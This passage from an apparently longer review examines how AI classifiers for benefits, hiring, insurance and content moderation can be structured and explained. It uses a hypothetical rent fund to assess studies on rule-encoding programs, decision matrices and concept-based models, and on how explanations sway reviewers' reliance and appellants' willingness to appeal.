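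For benefits decisions, though, officials should base the questions on the law. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that a model of past refusals may differ from the legal criteria in the cases where the difference matters most. If officials misapplied a rule, a tree learned from their decisions will contain the same mistake.

When the input is a table, the finished classifier may not need a language model. The method in *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) extracts rules from a language model's general knowledge and uses a few labelled examples to arrange them into an ordinary decision tree. Each step in the tree is a comparison that anyone can repeat, but the tree can't take free text, such as a letter, as input.

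### Letting a program apply the rules

Eligibility rules often contain exceptions to exceptions. The rent fund might require an income below $2,000, waive that limit if someone in the household is disabled, and reinstate it if the household owns a second home. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) asked language models to decide cases under rules of this kind.

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers reran each of the seven missed cases ten times, and the model got none of the 70 runs right. All seven mistakes were wrongful refusals. A prompt that warned the model about this type of mistake reduced wrongful refusals to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

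By April most of the original mistakes had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An operator who had tested the model in March would have been running a different classifier a month later without knowing it.

Simpson and colleagues instead have a language model translate the written rules into code once. Experts check the code, and a logic program applies it to every case. The program's results matched the researchers' encoding of the rules in all 225 of their test cases, which is expected because the program was running that encoding. A better test is their comparison on 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, an existing collection of legal tests. The program was significantly more accurate on these cases than each of three leading models. The researchers work for Aethis, which is piloting the system in UK immigration cases, where solicitors still make the decisions.

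With this design, a mistake in the code affects everyone in the same situation. If the code counts severance pay as income when the rules don't, the fund will refuse Carla and every other applicant like her. But the error is in one place, where a lawyer can find it, and one correction fixes it for everyone.

### Scoring options against written criteria

Employers rarely hire by strict conditions. They trade one quality off against another, and a decision matrix records how. Each option gets a score on each criterion, and each criterion has a weight. If $a_{ij}$ is the score of option $i$ on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the total is

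$$V_i = \sum_j w_j a_{ij}$$

In *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025), a language model gives the scores, from 1 to 9. In *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), the user writes a separate prompt for each criterion and the model replies with a score from 1 to 5. In the second method, a program measures whatever it can, such as the number of words.

Suppose an employer gives experience a weight of 0.5, language skills 0.3 and references 0.2, and interviews everyone with a total of at least 4. The model scores Gita 4, 2 and 5, for a total of 2.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 3.6. If it missed a language certificate on page three and her language score should have been 4, her total rises to 4.2 and she gets an interview. She could also challenge the weight for language skills by arguing that the job hardly requires a second language.

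The weights must also be justified. One established way to set them is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) combines with language models. People or a model compare the criteria in pairs, and the method calculates the weights and checks whether the comparisons are consistent. For example, someone who considers experience twice as important as language skills, and language skills three times as important as references, should consider experience six times as important as references.

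A matrix would be the wrong design for the rent fund because all of the fund's conditions are compulsory. A large debt to the landlord can't make up for an income over the limit.

Readers can also check the arithmetic without learning much about whether the scores are good. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, used decision matrices to judge 102 investment proposals that members of an online organisation had already voted on. The matrices that GPT-5 filled in led to the same decision as the vote on 53 proposals, whereas approving every proposal would have matched the vote on 70.

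The researchers consider it ten times worse to approve a proposal that the members rejected than to reject one they approved. Under that weighting, GPT-5 had the lowest penalty of the seven models, 76, but a program that rejected every proposal would have had a penalty of 70. The members may have voted badly, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5's scores were wrong, but the test gives no reason to trust them.

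### Restricting what the model may use

Insurers have to base some decisions on particular facts. An insurer deciding who is liable for a car collision, for example, should consider whether a driver ran a red light and must not consider a driver's nationality. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, built a classifier that has to work through a list of permitted concepts to decide whether an insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable.

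The list has eight concepts, such as whether the other driver took defensive action. For each one, the classifier compares every sentence of the accident report with an average of sentences that people labelled as examples of that concept, and keeps the highest similarity. It then multiplies each of the eight similarities by a weight and adds up the results. An expert fixed the sign of each weight in advance, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault can only raise the score for "liable".

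This reduced accuracy from 68.7% to 60.8%. On a public set of beer reviews, the same restriction reduced it from 84.2% to 77.4%. Versions that could learn their own concepts did as well as or slightly better than the unrestricted models, so the loss came from the particular concepts and the way the classifier had to use them.

The restriction also limits the classifier less than it seems to. The classifier's strongest concept for a sentence matched the one people had assigned only 45.9% of the time. The task is hard for people too, since the two firms that labelled the sentences agreed with each other 61.2% of the time, even on a lenient count. One of the eight concepts, "insured vehicle liable", nearly repeats the label, so an insurer that gave it as the reason would tell the driver almost nothing about why they were found liable. A narrower concept, such as running a red light, would give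 the driver something to dispute, but Kenny and Shah chose broad ones so that they would apply to many accidents.

### Steps that determine the label and steps that only accompany it

Farah's correction worked because the fund computes its decision only from the four answers. Other designs can produce a record that looks just like hers, but correcting a finding in it has no effect on the decision or the wrong effect.

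Concept-based models predict a set of named findings and then predict the label from them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes how a user can correct a finding and the model will update its label. But the named findings seldom cover everything relevant, so developers often add a hidden channel that carries other information directly to the final step, and a correction can then have the wrong effect on the label.

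Suppose the rent fund used such a model and recorded applicants' income without benefits. During training, the hidden channel learned to add them back. Hassan earns $1,000 and receives $600 in benefits, so the record shows $1,000, but the model effectively uses the correct figure of $1,600. An official notices the omission and changes the record to $1,600. The hidden channel still adds $600, so the model now effectively uses $2,200, and Hassan loses his rent money because of the correction.

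Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the harm from correcting only some of a model's findings has no upper limit, even in models that come arbitrarily close to meeting two conditions proposed as safeguards. In their experiments, the harm was greater when the list of findings left out more of what mattered to the decision. Training a model to do well after people had corrected every finding didn't reliably help when they corrected only some, as a busy official would. The researchers got much better results by also penalising the model during training whenever one more correction increased its error.

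Correcting a model's findings can also make its decisions much more accurate. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a model for diagnosing a severe lung condition was 79% accurate on its own and 96% accurate after its findings were corrected. Still, an operator that doesn't need a hidden channel can avoid the problem altogether by leaving it out.

In the method that Cahlik and colleagues propose, the model first writes a short reasoning sequence. For one mortgage application, the sequence was "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits record comparisons, such as whether the loan is large relative to the property's value, and the last records the decision to issue the mortgage. The model then receives this sequence twice, once with an instruction to answer and once with an instruction to explain. Neither text can influence the other, so the model can't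 write an explanation to suit its answer. However, correcting one of the comparisons might have no effect on the answer, because the sequence already contains the decision.

The researchers trained five models, each on 2,000 applications, to imitate an invented decision tree for mortgage applications. A model's answer and explanation led to the same decision in 82% to 88% of cases without the reasoning sequence, and in every case with it. On the tree with seven comparisons, the reasoning sequence raised agreement from about half of cases to at least 99.5%.

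Agreement doesn't show that the comparisons determine the answer. In a further test, the researchers randomly flipped digits in one model's sequences, and almost all the changes carried over into both the explanation and the answer. But they also flipped the last digit, which is the decision itself, so the model may be copying that digit into its answer and the others into its explanation. If a borrower then got the second digit corrected, the model might give a new explanation and the same refusal, whereas a program that followed the tree would work out the decision again. Flipping only the earlier digits would show whether the model is copying.

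Qian and colleagues recommend prompting the model to commit to an answer, then give specific facts, connect them to the answer in the language of the field, and restate the conclusion. Because the answer comes first, the later steps cannot determine the label.

Qian and colleagues found that models using this format answered correctly 83.9% of the time on their four yes-or-no tasks, three points more than with bare answers. It's hard to know why accuracy was higher. When they removed the instructions about how to present the answer, accuracy fell to 51.0% overall and to 35.1% on a finance task where bare answers had scored 94.3%. The models could clearly do that task, so the scoring program probably failed to find many of their answers in the looser text. Part of the format's advantage over other prompts may likewise come from making answers easier to find.

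An agency's explanation of a decision can serve as its justification on appeal. In California's food benefit programme, the notice an agency sends is often the only public justification for its decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) proposes checking the explanations in these notices against an encoded version of the programme's rules. If the rules don't support a refusal for the stated reason, the claimant has grounds to object.

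### A bare label one level down

A language model still produces each "yes" and "no" in Farah's tree, and nobody can see why. Nobody can tell from the record, for example, what made the model take 20 February as the end of her job. Splitting the decision has replaced one unexplained label with four. Jansen and Pehlke acknowledge that the model's own reasoning behind the scores in their matrices is hidden too.

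Splitting the decision into steps gives the fund questions that people can check. Anyone can find Farah's last day at work in her employer's letter, but they can't look up whether the fund should refuse her. If the model got that date wrong, Farah and the official can find the right one without knowing why the model made the mistake.

Ben benefits in the same way. His template might still influence the model's answers, but if the model classifies his income as over the limit and his bank statement shows $1,600, an official can overrule that answer without suspecting the template. The influence can go unnoticed only where nothing in the file contradicts the answer.

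The fund can make the model's answers easier to check by asking for facts instead of a yes-or-no judgment. If the model gives the date the job ended, a program can work out whether that was within six months, and a mistake in the date is easier to spot than a mistaken "no".

This doesn't work for every question. Suppose the fund also required applicants to have made a reasonable effort to find work. No document in the file can show whether an effort was reasonable, so a template could bias the answer without anyone noticing. The fund could ask how many jobs the person applied for and whether they turned any down, but an official would still have to decide how many applications are enough. Each extra question also adds a chance of a mistake.

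A neat record can also make a wrong decision seem more trustworthy than it is. Leonelli warns of this risk while proposing that language models pass their findings to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked conditions with probabilities attached. The network can catch some mistakes. If the model reports that a claimant is unemployed but seems to have a regular income, the network flags the conflict and the model rechecks the income evidence. But if the model keeps missing a certain kind of evidence, or experts have drawn the network incorrectly, the decision will be wrong even though its record is orderly and consistent.

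Leonelli's worked example needs this kind of scrutiny. An invented claimant has to meet four conditions for a benefit, and the network gives probabilities of 91% for unemployment, 83% for having no income, 97% for residence and 88% for contributions. It then gives an 87% probability of eligibility. If the law requires all four conditions, that figure can't be higher than 83%, the probability of the least likely condition. Either the network doesn't treat the conditions as compulsory or one of the numbers is wrong. A claimant's adviser could find the problem by comparing the five numbers, but would have had no reason to question the 87% if the network had returned only that figure.

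## Studies of how reasons affect reviewers and the people judged

Written reasons can help or mislead both the officials who review a classifier's refusals and the tenants who decide whether to appeal. Researchers have mostly studied reviewers through experiments in which people make decisions with an AI's help. They have studied the people judged through surveys and by observing what users do after a platform removes their posts.

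### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

A reviewer can overrule a correct label or accept a wrong one. Suppose a classifier is right in a share $p$ of cases, and the reviewer accepts a share $a$ of its correct labels and corrects a share $r$ of its wrong ones. The share of final decisions that are right is then

$$A = pa + (1-p)r$$

An explanation that makes people more willing to accept any decision raises $a$ and lowers $r$. When the classifier is right 90% of the time, raising $a$ from 80% to 90% and lowering $r$ from 50% to 20% increases overall accuracy from 77% to 83%, but the reviewer catches one mistake in five instead of one in two. A reviewer who approved everything unread would score 90%, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether review protects people like Ana.

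### Early experiments

By 2020 many studies had reported that explanations helped people make better decisions with AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those studies the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from an AI, which scored 87.0% by itself.

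The researchers recruited 1,626 people for tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which is what a label-only classifier provides. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

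On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. They got 89% right when they saw the AI's label and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of them could see those mistakes for themselves.

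Three years later, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 argue both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it was not. They asked 2,400 people to rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Arguments that non-hateful tweets were hateful raised the tweets' average rating from 3.16 to 3.64, and arguments that hateful tweets were not hateful lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. When people saw both arguments side by side, the averages barely changed.

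The study also reports that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, but that figure is less reliable than the ratings. It counts tweets on which the majority verdict of people who saw an explanation differed from the verdict of people who saw none. With only three raters per tweet, some verdicts would have differed by chance. The comparison group also saw no AI label, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of learning which answer the AI supported.

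### Newer experiments that include a bare answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses prepared using GPT-4o. Half of the responses were wrong. Some responses gave only the answer, and others added an explanation, links to sources, or both.

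| What people saw | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted so many wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Sources alone made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link only about 28% of the time.

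Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong and came without sources, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer said they would probably ask one, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation. An official who has no further questions about Ana's refusal is unlikely to check the date on her payslip.

Some explanations did reveal the mistake. In one, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier in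 other ways.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20 and gave each person ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, the newest model in any of these experiments. Six of the ten answers were correct.

| What people saw | Accepted a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Right overall |
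|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. People who read the explanations were the only group to beat ChatGPT-5's own accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

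Each group had 20 people, and the improvement in catching mistakes was 38 corrections out of 80 instead of 22. The paper gives identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the result for corrections is.

The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel of a pattern. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten puzzles each, again with 60% of the AI's answers correct. Those who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw the probabilities from a different model corrected 37.5%. The differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In a smaller experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was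 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

One likely reason for these mixed results is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it. Kim's participants could not use the question to check a claim about the human body, and a verbal description of a visual pattern is hard to match to the picture. A rent application is closer to an LSAT question because the evidence is in the file, but an official has to find it among many pages.

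A classifier's score can also help without anyone interpreting it. After their puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of using the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have given 69.5% correct answers, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers did not test the rule on a new group. It would also fail for a classifier that is confident about its mistakes, as many guard models are after they reason.

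### Persuasion where there is no answer key

Many labels are matters of judgment, so it is hard to say whether an explanation has misled anyone. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people classify news articles as left, centre or right, then showed them GPT-4's label with a brief or a detailed explanation and let them change their answers. The odds of switching were about three times as high after a detailed explanation as after a brief one. If 10% of people had switched after a brief explanation, that would mean 25% switching after a detailed one.

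People also became more confident whether or not GPT-4's label matched the rating of the article's publisher. That rating is a weak standard because a right-wing newspaper can publish a neutral article, so some people who moved away from it may have been correct. Everyone saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much a label alone would have persuaded them. But it suggests that an operator could change how often officials agree with a classifier just by making its explanations longer.

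### Evidence that a reviewer can check

The effect of sources in Kim's experiment suggests that reviewers may do better with the evidence than with an argument about it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares the two directly. Participants judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct, using either the whole document, a tool that retrieved the most relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer.

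People given the retrieved passages judged about as well as those given the whole document, and worked faster. People given the explanations were also fast, but they relied too much on the AI and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse. For the rent fund, this is a reason to show an official the payslip that the classifier read rather than a paragraph about Ana's finances.

Professional moderators have less time for each decision than most participants in experiments. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) found that structured explanations of why a post broke the rules made social media moderators faster, while generic, pre-written ones had no effect. The second result is unsurprising, since 80% of the moderators said they looked at generic explanations only when in doubt and 12% said they ignored them. Faster decisions help a platform, but they don't show that moderators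 caught more of the classifier's mistakes.

### Trust in an unfavourable ruling

People who receive a decision, unlike reviewers, usually want it to be wrong. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study of how explanations affect these people, which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised in November 2026. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received no explanation.

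On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell:

| Explanation | Average intention to appeal (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How the AI reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

These are moderate changes on a seven-point scale. The release doesn't report how much individual answers varied, which is needed to compare the effect with those in other studies. People who received an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing.

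Explaining how the AI works tells people nothing about their own case, yet it produced 0.80 of the 0.93-point fall that came with explaining the recommendation. So most of the effect can't have come from people learning why they lost. They may have concluded, reasonably, that a system the court could describe was more likely to be right. They may also have felt better treated. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to feeling respected. But they varied only the explanations, not how respected people felt, so that figure depends on how people's answers to different questions were related.

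Consistent with this result, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be very different from what one person needs to understand and act on a decision about them. It adds that people may need an expert to help interpret the information. Where a human makes the final decision, as a judge does in court, the person affected also needs to know how that human used the model's recommendation.

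An imagined ruling has further limits. Ana knows her own income, so she could recognise a false reason immediately. Someone who imagines losing a case has no such knowledge, so they have little chance of finding a mistake in the explanation. They also risk nothing by accepting the ruling, and appealing takes no money or effort. A real tenant might appeal against a well-explained refusal because the alternative is eviction, or give up on a strong case because the form is long and the deadline is near. A score of 5.26 for intention doesn't measure what share of people would file an appeal.

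### Reasons for removed posts

In 2019 Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million posts on Reddit, a site of thousands of communities with their own rules and moderators. Their abstract, reproduced in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*, reports that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of future removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. In a companion survey of 907 users whose posts moderators had removed, Jhaver et al. (2019) found that those who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

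A newer study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, covering about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts, supports the same conclusion. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports that users broke fewer rules and received more upvotes after having a post removed, and that both effects were stronger when moderators gave reasons or guidelines.

These studies observed moderators' ordinary behaviour, and moderators don't give explanations at random. They may explain a rule to a newcomer who has made an honest mistake and say nothing to a spammer. The newcomer would probably have broken fewer rules afterwards even without the explanation.

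The effect may also depend on the offence. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Elaborate explanations were associated with less repeated rule-breaking after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They identified removals by moderators' explanatory messages, so they could compare different kinds of message but could not compare removals with and without reasons.

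Users were most likely to comply after a removal by a bot. In this study, complying means neither cutting back sharply on posting nor continuing to break the rules. The result is good evidence that people can accept automated notices, but it doesn't show that the removals were right. If a bot wrongly removes a post about breast cancer as sexual content and explains the rule against nudity, the user may stop mentioning the disease. In the data, that user looks the same as one who has learned to follow the rules. None of these Reddit results concern appeals.

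### What a fall in appeals can mean

Members of the public in workshops described in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) thought an explanation could either help people appeal or lead them not to. One participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others thought that people who understood a decision might realise they had no reason to appeal, or might prefer advice on what to improve. A good explanation could therefore reduce appeals by sparing people hopeless ones, but a merely convincing one could also do so by persuading people to accept wrong decisions.

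Suppose the rent fund refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without reasons, 40% of both groups appeal. The fund then starts giving reasons, and the number of appeals halves. Two very different things could have happened:

| | No reasons | Reasons that people understand | Reasons that only persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals appealed, out of 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Correct refusals appealed, out of 900 | 360 | 140 | 180 |
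| All appeals | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of appeals that are justified | 10% | 30% | 10% |

The last two columns have the same total, 200, but differ in whether people appeal against wrong decisions more often than against right ones. People appeal against 60% of wrong decisions and 16% of right ones in the middle column, but against 20% of each in the last column.

The fund can't rely on the success rate of appeals alone. If only 10 people with wrong refusals and 40 with correct ones appealed, 20% of appeals would be justified, twice the original share, but 90 wrongly refused tenants would not have appealed. To find such tenants, the fund has to recheck a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not. The officials rechecking them should see the documents but not the classifier's label or reasons, which might persuade them too.

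The classifier's explanation can also persuade reviewers to reject a valid appeal. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrongly refused tenants appeal. If the reviewers catch half of those mistakes, 30 tenants get their money. If the reviewers read the explanation first and catch only a fifth, 12 do. The fund should therefore count how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones end in reversal, with and without reasons.

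It could find out by giving reasons to a random half of refused applicants and only the label to the rest, if the law allows a bare refusal and everyone can get the reasons on request. None of the studies above did this. If one refusal in ten is wrong, officials would have to recheck about 1,000 refusals in each half to find 100 wrong ones. That would be a lot of work for a city fund but manageable for a national benefits agency.
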